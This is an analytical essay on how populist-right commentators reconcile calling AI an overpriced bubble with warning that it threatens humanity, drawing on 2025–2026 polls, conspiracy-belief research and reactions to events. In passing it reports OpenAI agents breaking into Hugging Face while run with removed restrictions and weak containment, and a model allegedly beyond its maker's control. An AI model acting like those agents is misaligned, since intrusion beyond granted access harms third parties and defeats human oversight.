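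The objection doesn't affect the claim about price, since a company can have a billion eager customers and still be overvalued. Stokes seems to agree, because elsewhere in the same article he wrote of trillions of dollars' worth of data centers that companies might or might not build "before the investment bubble pops". He disputes the claim about demand, and the revenue figures of 2026 have mostly supported him. Conservative opponents of AI don't need the complaint about resources to make their case. An essay in Compact that urged conservatives to reject generative AI called claims about its resource use "empirically overblown".

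### "Nobody wants it" and "it will take every job"

Similarly, AI can't be both useless to customers and a threat to everyone's livelihood, because employers will not replace their workers with something nobody wants.

Populists could answer that employers want AI and ordinary people don't. This may well be true, but it gives up the demand claim, because AI companies have a business if employers are willing to pay the full cost, however much the public dislikes AI.

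They could also answer that employers use AI as an excuse. Scherer argued that many companies that blamed layoffs on AI had hired too many people during the pandemic and would have dismissed them anyway, a practice known as "AI-washing". Workers can lose their jobs this way even if the software is useless. But an employer who dismisses people whose work still needs doing has to replace them with something, and Scherer noted that some companies quietly rehired the people they had let go. AI-washing therefore cannot explain the loss of all jobs, though it can explain some losses. Nor does it explain every case so far, since Stokes reported that the software company Salesforce had cut 4,000 support workers and relied on AI instead.

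AI that is not worth its cost can still take jobs for as long as investors subsidize it. For example, a clerk might cost an employer $60,000 a year, while an AI system that can do the same work costs $80,000 a year to run. If its maker sells it for $30,000 and investors cover the rest, the employer saves $30,000 a year by replacing the clerk. When the investors stop covering the difference, the price rises to $80,000 and the employer hires a clerk again. But if the running cost has fallen to $40,000 by then, the employer will pay the full cost and the clerk's job won't come back.

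AI can cause permanent job losses only if it is worth what it costs. Populists can consistently say that AI is not worth its cost today and that a better version will take everyone's job in 2035. But the claim that AI will permanently take every job contradicts the claim that nobody will ever pay for it.

### Four ways to join the messages

The claims that AI shares are overpriced and that AI might kill everyone can both be true and still be unrelated. A commentator who wants to combine them into a single case against AI needs an argument that connects them.

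The two claims may be connected, because people who are careless with money may also be careless with AI. Bannon could build most of this argument from his own statements, since he has called the industry's leaders both irresponsible and incompetent. "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything," he said in the "boy geniuses" broadcast, according to Media Matters.

The argument works only if the builders are brilliant engineers with poor judgment, as Bannon described them, because a team too incompetent to build a superintelligence can't lose control of one. Newport saw an example of such judgment in the case of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In his account, the company wanted a high score on a hacking test so badly that it took a fairly common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran the agents with poor containment. He compared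 this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the highway, hoping that one would stay intact long enough to win a navigation contest.

If financial pressure makes AI companies careless, the bubble is a cause of the danger. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that AI companies had borrowed heavily because they were racing each other to build artificial general intelligence, and that the race had made them extraordinarily willing to take risks that the public shares. A company with loans to repay has a reason to release models before it finishes testing them. Newport allowed that OpenAI's interest in selling shares may have played a part, but he attributed most of the recklessness to a sincere belief that the fate of humanity depends on winning the race. If he is right, a crash would take away the companies' money but would not make the believers more careful.

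Other critics argue that the attempt to build superintelligence does harm even if it fails. This was Newport's main point, and Joe Allen had made a version of it two years earlier. In an autumn 2024 essay on his site, joebot.xyz, Allen compared himself to an atheist looking at a cult. The god may not exist, he wrote, but "the charlatan can still build a massive temple", take money from the faithful and stage miracles to keep them enthusiastic. He expected people to call AI a tool, then a teacher, then a friend and finally God, and to defer to it more at each stage. He did not rule out real superintelligence, and he raised a third possibility, that the prophecies would come true "just enough to keep the enterprise going". He also warned readers about "dystopian bullshitters" as well as futurist salesmen.

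Allen's essay is the best attempt by a populist to reconcile the claims that AI is a bubble and that it threatens humanity, because his alarm does not depend on believing the people who sell AI. The essay in Compact reaches a similar position out of concern for culture. It argues that AI will destroy the American way of life "even if AI does not end life on earth", because chatbots that imitate people are already changing how people think and live together.

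This kind of argument is sound, but the harm from a failed attempt is smaller than the harm Bannon warns of. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Someone who starts by fearing that machines will rule people and falls back on this argument when challenged is now defending a different claim.

The public could also pay whether AI succeeds or fails. O'Sullivan described a "heads-we-win, tails-you-lose" arrangement, in which private investors keep the profits from any breakthrough and the public is left with the costs if the breakthroughs stall. Horowitz has argued for a year that the public would bear the costs of failure. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) warned on November 30 that Washington was drifting back to the doctrine of "too big to fail", with Republicans "leading the charge". He cited Nvidia, where Trump had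 intervened to restore Jensen Huang as chief executive and the company's shares had soared. Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026) reported that critics on the left saw the intervention as the industry's first government bailout. Deciding who runs a company is very different from paying its debts, but the intervention does show that the president was willing to step in when a large AI company was in trouble.

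The claim that the public also loses if AI succeeds is less certain. Workers could lose their jobs and their bargaining power, as Bannon fears. They could also gain from cheaper goods, better medicine and the shares in their pension funds, so anyone who says the public loses "either way" has to show that the losses would be larger. The coin toss also leaves out the outcome that worries Bannon most, a superintelligence escaping control, in which investors would lose along with everyone else.

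Populists could usefully tie their opposition to bailouts more closely to the danger of AI. A company that expects the government to cover its losses will take bigger risks and build faster, including toward superintelligence. People who fear AI therefore have a reason to oppose a federal backstop besides the cost to taxpayers. In his Blaze Media column, Horowitz bases his case entirely on that cost.

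The remaining argument is that weak systems can do damage if people give them power. Rickards made this argument about trading programs and nuclear weapons, and it is consistent with his view that superintelligence is impossible. The *War Room* episode in which Allen discussed AI in the war with Iran offers a military example. According to StationLM's summary, AI had cut some decisions from hours or days to seconds. Outside the seven outlets, Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, wrote at Hot Air that doom was overhyped but cyberattacks and control over information were real dangers.

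Rickards's argument is the easiest of the four to support, because it depends only on machines that already exist. It fits badly with the demand claim, since armies and banks would hand power to these systems only if they wanted them. It also calls for a different remedy, because a rule that keeps AI away from nuclear weapons would address his fear but would not stop a company from building a superintelligence.

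Allen and Rickards each offer an argument that covers both messages. Horowitz doesn't need one, because he makes only the financial case. Bannon comes close with his remarks about irresponsible builders, but he has mostly made the two charges on different occasions. Carlson moved from data centers to Hinton's warning without connecting them. Blaze Media alternates between the two messages because its contributors do. Stokes compared two of the critics' complaints there, but only to argue that they conflict.

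None of the four arguments would reconcile Rickards with Max Tegmark. When Bannon promoted Rickards in episode 4870, he had just heard Tegmark call for a ban on superintelligence. Bannon can't consistently believe both that superintelligence will "never" arrive, as Rickards says, and that it needs to be banned.

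## Whether audiences believe both messages

The day after Steve Bannon promoted James Rickards in episode 4870, YouGov began polling 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo. The survey, which ran from October 23 to 27 (Yahoo/YouGov 2025), asked how likely five predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". One was that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", which is close to Rickards's view. Another was that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, which is Bannon's fear. Most respondents called each of these two conflicting predictions likely.

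| Called very or somewhat likely | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will never surpass human intelligence | 61% | 64% | 57% | 64% |
| Humans will be unable to control AI | 63% | 59% | 66% | 66% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% | 48% | 56% | 57% |
| Smallest possible share who called both of the first two likely | 24% | 23% | 23% | 30% |

Out of every 100 adults, 61 thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 63 expected humans to lose control of it. At least 24 must have thought both predictions likely, because only 39 did not hold the first view. The overlap could be as large as 61, and it would be about 38 if the two answers were unrelated. Among Republicans, the overlap was at least about 30 percent.

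Many people therefore accept both ideas, though they may not be contradicting themselves. A machine could escape human control without surpassing people in general. People also use "likely" loosely, and someone who calls a one-in-three chance "somewhat likely" can say it of two outcomes that exclude each other. Only 22 percent thought it "very likely" that AI would never surpass people, and 25 percent that people would lose control of it, so possibly nobody gave that answer to both. YouGov offered no "not sure" option for these predictions, although it did for most of its other questions about AI. Only about ten people skipped each prediction, so some of the answers probably came from people with no opinion.

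Republicans gave more emphatic answers than Democrats in both directions. Twenty-nine percent of Republicans thought it very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, compared with 19 percent of Democrats. More Republicans were also sure that humans would lose control of AI (30 percent against 21) and that AI would destroy humanity (27 percent against 15). The same Republicans may have answered every question emphatically, or one group may have agreed strongly with Rickards and another with Bannon.

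The Yahoo/YouGov poll can't show whether populist outlets led Republicans to call both predictions likely, because it sorted people by party and vote, not by the programs they follow. Many Republicans have never heard *War Room*. At least 23 percent of Democrats also called both predictions likely, and few of them can have got the idea from Bannon.

### Doubts about the boom and about the technology

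Rickards's "never" is only one meaning of "AI is hype." The phrase can also be a claim about price, which is closer to what the polling company Verasight measured in *74% of Americans expect the AI boom to continue* (2026). About seven weeks after Sarah Friar's remark about a backstop, Verasight began asking 1,000 adults whether they expected the AI boom to continue or crash in 2026. Seventy-four percent expected it to continue, 15 percent expected a crash and 11 percent were not sure.

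The 15 percent probably understates belief in a bubble. Someone who thought AI shares were overpriced but expected them to fall in 2028 should have answered "continue", as should someone who took "boom" to mean the spread of chatbots rather than the price of shares. Verasight's summary gives no figures by party and does not compare the answers with people's fears about AI. But if only 15 percent expected a crash that year, at most 15 percent can have expected both that and an eventual loss of control.

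At least 24 percent of respondents called both "never" and a loss of control likely, though the two can hardly both happen. In the Yahoo survey, at most 15 percent of adults expected both a crash and a loss of control, which are compatible. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different samples and very different questions, but it suggests that people don't choose their beliefs about AI by checking whether they fit together.

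The public also doubts the technology itself. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, 2026, and asked how AI compared with professionals at 22 tasks and how it would compare in a decade. Each person rated 15 of the tasks.

| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
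| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The second column shows that people expected AI to be only slightly better at most of these tasks after another decade of development. That is hard to reconcile with the 63 percent who, five months earlier, had expected AI to become too advanced to control, unless they thought this would take much longer than ten years. When YouGov let people choose several words to describe how they felt about advances in AI, 47 percent chose "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". These shares add up to less than 100 percent, so anywhere from none to 38 percent of people could have chosen both.

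The claim that nobody wants AI has less support in the polling. Fifty-eight percent of the adults in the Yahoo survey had used a chatbot. Among those users, 86 percent of Republicans found chatbots helpful, the same share as among Democrats. These users may not be willing to pay the full cost, but their experience contradicts some populists' description of AI as useless.

Populist complaints about data centers have found a larger audience. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one from February and March and the other from June and July. Republican opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 39 to 54 percent between the surveys, while the share of Republicans who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 38 to 36 percent.

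### How many people expect a catastrophe

Estimates of how many Americans expect AI to end humanity depend heavily on the question. The Yahoo survey found 53 percent. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported 27 percent in a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. The difference in samples doesn't explain the gap, because the Yahoo figure for registered voters was also 53 percent. Opinion may have changed in seven months, but the share is unlikely to have halved while AI was becoming more capable. More probably, many people who don't really expect a disaster will agree that one is "somewhat likely" at some unspecified time if they have to choose an answer.

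YouGov has often asked how concerned people are about AI ending humanity instead of how likely they think it is. In 2023, it asked 20,810 adults about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. Concern rose again between March and June 2025, according to YouGov (2025). A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the question ambiguous. Some people may answer based on how probable they think extinction is, and others based on how bad it would be. Someone in the second group could reasonably answer "very concerned" even if they put the chance at one in a thousand.

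The wording of the question affects which party looks more frightened. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to predict that AI would destroy humanity. But when YouGov asked about concern that "a technology", not necessarily AI, would end the human race, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1, 2026, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to protect the public's interests.

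Axios (2026) reported a Harris poll in which 44 percent of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. It suggested that Trump's support for AI might be reassuring Republicans. If so, Bannon is competing with Trump for the same audience.

The Argument also reported how two answers combined, which Yahoo did not. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought extinction likely, and 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So roughly 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue, hardly more than the 5 or 6 percent among everyone else. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives. People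 can easily hold a belief that has so little influence on their priorities alongside one that contradicts it, because nothing forces them to choose.

### Republican voters and government testing

Support for regulation is easier to find than fear of extinction. On May 22, 2026, the day after Trump called off the order on testing AI models, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of Republican voters. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that 79 percent wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security.

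The Institute campaigns for rules of this kind and organized the statement against superintelligence that Bannon signed, so it had an interest in a high number. A sponsor's choice of questions can affect the result of even an honest poll, and Kahn gives neither the wording nor the number of voters polled.

Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had published its questions along with a similar result. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters from May 8 to 10, and 77 percent supported testing advanced AI for national security risks before release. But ARI described the plan as one that Trump was considering, which gave his supporters a reason to favor it. It also asked about testing immediately after asking how worried respondents were that terrorists, criminals or hostile governments would exploit AI, and 83 percent said they were worried.

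Both sponsors wanted to find support, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A better check is the survey that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center ran in June and July, in which 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 9 percent said too much. Most Republicans therefore do support more regulation, but they may not share Bannon's reasons. Someone who fears that China will use AI to attack a power station has good reason to want testing, even if no machine will ever escape human control.

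### Dead and alive

Psychologists have studied whether people believe contradictory claims, mostly by asking about conspiracy theories. For *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton asked 137 British psychology students how far they agreed with several theories about Princess Diana's death. Students who were more inclined to believe that she had faked her death were also more inclined to believe that business enemies of the Fayed family had killed her. The correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a second study, 102 students rated theories about Osama bin Laden, and the correlation between believing that he was already dead before the American raid and believing that he was still alive was 0.21. This correlation disappeared once the researchers took account of the belief that the authorities were hiding something. They concluded that a general distrust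 of officials made both stories attractive.

*A Bioweapon or a Hoax?* (Imhoff and Lamberty, 2020) found the same kind of relationship during the pandemic. It reports two studies in the United States, with 220 and 288 people, and one in Britain, with 298. People who suspected that someone had deliberately created the coronavirus were also more likely to suspect that the pandemic was a hoax. But belief in a hoax was more closely linked to ignoring measures against infection, while belief in a man-made virus was more closely linked to stockpiling and other preparations for oneself.

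A positive correlation sounds like evidence that many people believe both theories, but it doesn't require that. Here are invented answers from 100 people.

| | Believe Diana faked her death | Reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Believe she was murdered | 4 | 10 |
| Reject it | 6 | 80 |

The correlation in this table is 0.25, as in the study of Diana, even though only 4 people believe both theories and most of those who believe one reject the other. The correlation is positive because 80 people reject both, which makes belief in the faked death rare among those who reject the murder. Only 7 percent of that group believe in the faked death, compared with 4 of the 14 people (29 percent) who believe in the murder.

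With a rating scale, the correlation can be positive even if nobody believes either theory. Suppose half the participants answer 1 ("strongly disagree") to both questions and the other half answer 3 ("slightly disagree") to both. The correlation is then 1, because the people who disagree more firmly with one theory also disagree more firmly with the other.

In *Just Dead, Not Alive*, van Prooijen and colleagues (2023) tested many pairs of contradictory theories in four studies with more than 7,000 participants. They again found positive correlations, but these came mainly from people who disbelieved both theories rather than people who believed both. They argued that the earlier correlations had mostly arisen the same way.

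Their argument can't explain away the Yahoo survey. Most people reject the idea that Diana faked her death, but most respondents called each of the two predictions about AI likely, and majorities that large must overlap by at least 24 percent of respondents, whatever the correlation. If the overlap were exactly 24 percent, the correlation would be strongly negative, at about -0.6. The correlation therefore doesn't show how many people hold both views, and a pollster who wants to know has to count them.

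The conspiracy studies also bear only indirectly on AI for other reasons. Diana's death is a past event with a single true explanation, whereas a person can reasonably think several different futures are possible. Most of the populists' claims about AI are also compatible, so believing both that the shares are overpriced and that the machines are dangerous needs no psychological explanation. The most useful idea in the studies is the role of distrust. If contempt for AI executives leads people to accept any charge against them, distrust of AI companies should predict both answers in a survey like Yahoo's, and the link between the answers should weaken once researchers control for that distrust.

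### How people reason about AI

People who talk about AI for a living also reach opposing conclusions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind each, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which is popular with technologists. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers. On existential risk, the researchers found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Of the 9,222 possible pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion, 40 had both conclusions from the same speaker.

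Fewer than 40 speakers may have held both views, since one guest with five optimistic conclusions and four pessimistic ones would account for 20 pairs. The researchers left these pairs out because they were studying disagreement between different people, so they did not test whether guests had contradicted themselves. Many probably had not, since a guest can think both that today's fears about AI-made weapons are exaggerated and that a later system will be uncontrollable.

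The models classified 82 percent of the pairs from different speakers as conclusions that no single person could hold together. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and seldom about present facts. Rickards and Max Tegmark, for example, disagree about what machines will become. A listener would have trouble noticing such disagreements, because speakers often leave premises out. Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76 percent of the conclusions. When Bannon says that nobody can unwind AI but does not explain why, the audience has to supply the reason, which makes his reasoning hard to compare with what Rickards wrote.

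People may also think about AI differently from one topic to the next. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts to find "frames", the ready-made patterns people use to interpret something new. One of the main disputes they found was whether AI is a passive tool or something like a mind. A listener might think of AI as an overpriced tool during a segment on the stock market and as a hostile mind during a segment on Mythos, and never compare the two. This is conjecture about listeners, since the interviews were with professionals.

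Opinions formed this way are somewhat unstable, as one would expect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 on AI's impact on the country and 0.55 on data centers. Many people's answers had shifted within four months, though the correlations are too high for people to have been answering at random.

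### Whether one message weakens the other

If calling AI a bubble made people less worried about its dangers, outlets that carry both messages would weaken their own warnings. The closest evidence comes from a dispute among critics of AI, some of whom have complained that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms such as biased software.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe,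 whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that worrying about one danger of AI doesn't reduce worry about another, at least shortly after someone reads a headline. It is weaker evidence about the populists' two messages. Neither a biased hiring program nor an uncontrollable superintelligence makes the other less plausible, but the claim that "AI is only autocomplete" does make such a superintelligence less plausible. Hoes and Gilardi did not include headlines about a bubble, so their experiments don't show whether that message would reduce fear that AI threatens humanity.

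Whether audiences believe both messages probably depends on which kind of "hype" they hear about. An experiment could randomly assign people to read that AI shares are overpriced, that AI cannot really think, or something unrelated, and then ask them all how likely humans are to lose control of AI. The article about share prices should make little difference, but if readers connect the two ideas, the one about thinking should lower their estimate. To reliably detect a drop from 50 to 45 percent, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group. They would also learn more by recruiting regular *War Room* listeners rather than Republicans in general, and by asking the same people again some weeks later.

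## What the commentators did when events tested their claims

Conflicting beliefs about AI are easier to notice in commentators than in survey respondents, because large events in politics or business prompt commentators to take public positions on known dates. From mid-2025 to the end of 2026, Trump, the AI companies and the stock market repeatedly gave the populist right reasons to change its views.

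Commentators might follow the president, the market or the evidence about AI, and an event can show which only when these conflict. If an AI company reports a loss, its shares fall and Trump insults its chief executive, a host who attacks the company that evening could be following any of the three. The most informative events are those in which commentators had to give something up, such as the president's favor or an earlier prediction.

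### The preemption fights of 2025

Administration officials, including David Sacks, supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House had put in its budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The vote overstates opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they knew they had lost. It is also a weak test of the commentators, since anyone on the right who attacked the moratorium that summer ended up on the same side as nearly every Republican senator.

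Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws that could cost a state some of its federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump was relying on lawsuits and financial pressure while his advisers drafted a bill.

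From then on, opponents of preemption were opposing Trump himself as well as his advisers. *War Room* still did not support preemption. Less than six weeks later, Bannon gave airtime to Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell's account of four coalitions in the White House. Perrotta quoted her as saying they were "competing for the president's attention". On this account, Trump has not really decided anything, and the wrong people have merely reached him first. Bannon could therefore attack the policy without attacking the president who had signed it.

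### The Humans First letter

In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed an open letter to Trump on AI, which Axios' *Scoop* first reported. Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the longtime Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organized the letter. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* named other signatories, including Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, and dozens of pastors and local activists. It also named two people from groups that campaign on AI, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's organization. Of the people Axios and The Decoder named, only Bannon speaks for one of the seven outlets.

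The signatories wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. Google, Microsoft, xAI and other companies had already agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for national security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). The letter would have made testing compulsory and let the government block a release. Suppose government testers find that a new model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous virus in 3 attempts out of 100. The company can release the model anyway if the tests are voluntary, but has to fix the fault first if it needs approval. Axios reported that even the officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval.

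The letter compared AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. Its main examples of danger were AI that could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. These are catastrophic risks, but none of them requires a machine that escapes human control, so James Rickards could have signed the letter without giving up his belief that superintelligence will never arrive. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level". Its demands did go further than his earlier warnings, which Axios described as mostly about lost jobs, but it described the danger more cautiously than he had in his own broadcasts.

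It was also careful with Trump. The signatories blamed "unelected elites" and said the companies could not be trusted to police themselves, but praised the president's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership". Trump had given them some reason for hope. After meeting Xi Jinping the week before, he said the two had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", the Washington Examiner reported.

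On May 21, three days after the letter became public, Trump called off an order that would have set up a voluntary scheme, much less than the signatories wanted. Kahn's headline credited "tech billionaires" with changing his mind. Bannon was still asking for tougher restrictions in September, whereas someone who took his lead from Trump would have dropped the demand for mandatory testing once the president had rejected something weaker. Bannon had to defy the White House to do this, though polls of Republican voters that spring suggest he did not have to defy the public.

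### September 14: Trump calls AI fears a hoax

The sharpest test came over the weekend of September 12, when Dario Amodei published an essay promising to slow Anthropic's work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could study the threats. His two main reasons were that AI was getting better at improving itself and that nobody had noticed OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, both bitter rivals of Anthropic, quickly endorsed the essay.

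Trump replied on Monday, September 14, with a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He told Jensen Huang's audience in Los Angeles by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over".

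Two of Trump's points were about AI rather than his enemies. He argued that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China, and he asked why chief executives would request regulations that could cripple their own companies. He meant the question to cast doubt on the executives, but it counts against the theory that their warnings are a sales pitch, because a company that asks for rules that would hurt it is behaving more like one that believes its own warnings.

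The usual answer is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. If every new model had to pass tests that cost $50 million, a company with $60 billion in yearly revenue could easily pay for them. But a start-up with $20 million in the bank couldn't release anything, and neither could volunteers who give their models away. Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts had suggested something similar the week before, when they called the alarm a "psyop" tied to the coming election and to the growing threat from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run.

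Regulatory capture could explain why three rivals agreed, because all of them would gain from rules that shut out newcomers. A real danger could explain it equally well. Amodei's promise to slow his own company's work fits a real danger better, since a firm that only wanted to burden its competitors would not need to make it. But he had only just made the promise, and it would not burden Anthropic until the company held something back.

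Trump's position that Monday therefore conflicted with the evidence. He did not dispute that the July break-in had happened, and he did not explain why it should not worry anyone. Commentators had to decide whether to go along with him.

### September 15: Bannon follows Sanders onto the stage

Bannon answered a day later at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the Future of Life Institute had organized. Bernie Sanders, who spoke first, called the president's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" and warned that AI more intelligent than people would escape their control. Bannon then said that Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk". He added that the two of them obviously had "a quite different opinion of the president", but that they had to rise above partisanship.

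Bannon repeated his alarm about AI within a day of Trump's calling such fears a hoax, on a program with one of the president's best-known opponents. This is the best evidence that his alarm does not depend on Trump's approval. He had presumably agreed to speak before Trump's post, so he would have had to cancel to avoid the clash. But he could have talked only about jobs or China.

Bannon's praise of Sanders doesn't show that he was following the evidence, however. He had said in mid-2025 that AI "must be stopped", long before the July break-in or Amodei's essay, so these events fit what he already thought. His response to reassuring news is more informative. When Joe Allen told him in April that Anthropic could simply switch Mythos off, Bannon kept saying that the company had lost control of it.

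Bannon also differed from Sanders over who should act. Sanders wanted Congress to legislate and planned to introduce a ban on superintelligence the following week. Bannon preferred executive action by Trump, because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while". He was right about the delay, since the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections, and Shepard and Birnbaum thought Congress was unlikely to pass a law before the end of the year.

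But Trump had ruled out guardrails the day before. Even a willing president can only use powers that Congress has already granted, and companies would probably sue over an order that made them seek approval for every frontier model. A successor could also cancel the order, as Trump cancelled Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Bannon's preference makes more sense politically, because as long as he asks Trump to act, he doesn't have to back a bill written by Sanders or admit that the president is the main obstacle.

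His remarks about China might have given him a reply to Trump. Curi reported that Bannon said that same day that he wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party, and then turned to regulation at home. If China could not obtain American chips or copy American models, the United States could slow down without falling behind. That would answer House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said on Tuesday that a moratorium was impossible because "we will lose the race". The reply depends on whether a quarantine would work. China makes its own chips, and a model's weights are a file that a spy can copy.

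Johnson said that Congress would "potentially" need to impose guardrails, although it would take time. He needed Trump's goodwill far more than a podcaster does, and he still declined to call the danger a hoax. Disagreeing with the president that week was unusual on the right, but it did not mean breaking with the party.

Bannon also made his financial argument from the same stage. He accused AI executives of wanting "to socialize all the risk with the American people", including through "potential bailouts when they come", while they kept the profits. He had usually made his two charges against the industry on separate occasions. Here he made them together while the stock market was booming, so his criticism was not following the market.

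### What five outlets published that week

Other outlets responded to Trump's posts very differently, but some only reported his view while others adopted it. "Trump calls AI fears a hoax" reports what he said and is true whether or not the fears are justified, whereas "Trump exposes AI hoax" endorses his view, because "exposes" implies that the fears really are a hoax.

| Outlet | What appeared on September 14 or 15 | How it relates to Trump's view |
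|---|---|---|
| The Conservative Treehouse | A post calling the demands for rules a scheme and predicting an AI attack in October | Adopts it and adds a plot |
| WorldNetDaily | A headline in which Trump "shatters" fears of AI | Reports it in approving words |
| *War Room* | Bannon's speech at the summit, not on the show itself | Contradicts it |
| *The Tucker Carlson Show* | No record found | Unknown |
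| Breitbart | No record found | Unknown |

In a headline on WorldNetDaily (WND), Joe Kovacs described Trump as shattering "apocalyptic A.I. fears as a scam". The verb implies that Trump disproved the fears, when he had only denied them. Kovacs also repeated Trump's comparison with "Russia collusion" without distancing himself from it. Still, headline writers like strong verbs, and one headline is weak evidence of the site's overall view of AI.

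The Conservative Treehouse left less room for doubt. Sundance, the blog's main writer, published *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized* (2026) the same afternoon as Trump's posts. He accused Barack Obama, Musk and Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture" and predicted an "October surprise", an event timed to sway an election. He wrote that somebody had probably already created an AI virus and broken into its target, which might be the banks, the airlines or the power grid. He said the attack would come within weeks, and that Obama and his allies would then say they had warned everyone and blame Trump and Sacks.

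Sundance accepted the scare claim as an accusation about motives, agreeing with Trump that the people demanding rules had a hidden purpose. But he disagreed that the technology was harmless and considered the catastrophic risk real. He expected AI to take over a major institution and perhaps injure people. He also pointed out that AI developers lack the legal protection that websites have for what their users post, and he expected an AI insurance industry to develop as a result.

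Sundance could have treated any attack as confirmation of his theory, whoever was responsible. If criminals had used AI to shut down a bank in October, most people would have credited Amodei with foresight, while Sundance would have thought him guilty. The prediction was still more useful than most because it had a deadline. No such attack dominated the end of the campaign. An analysis of the election in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. No correction from Sundance has come to light.

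He linked to a warning he had written on Christmas Day 2024 that Trump's own cabinet would probably expand the surveillance state. He already distrusted the government, and Trump's posts gave him a new example to cite, so he wasn't simply repeating the president. But the speed of his reply suggests that he spent little time considering whether Amodei's reasons for concern were good, and he didn't discuss them.

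No comment by Carlson or Breitbart on Trump's posts has been found from those days. Either may have said something that nobody transcribed or archived, so the lack of a record doesn't show that they stayed silent, let alone that they agreed with him. Carlson's response would have been especially interesting because in May he had presented Geoffrey Hinton's warning as terrifying, and he would have had to reverse himself to join Trump in calling it a hoax.

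### Party loyalty as a pressure on outlets

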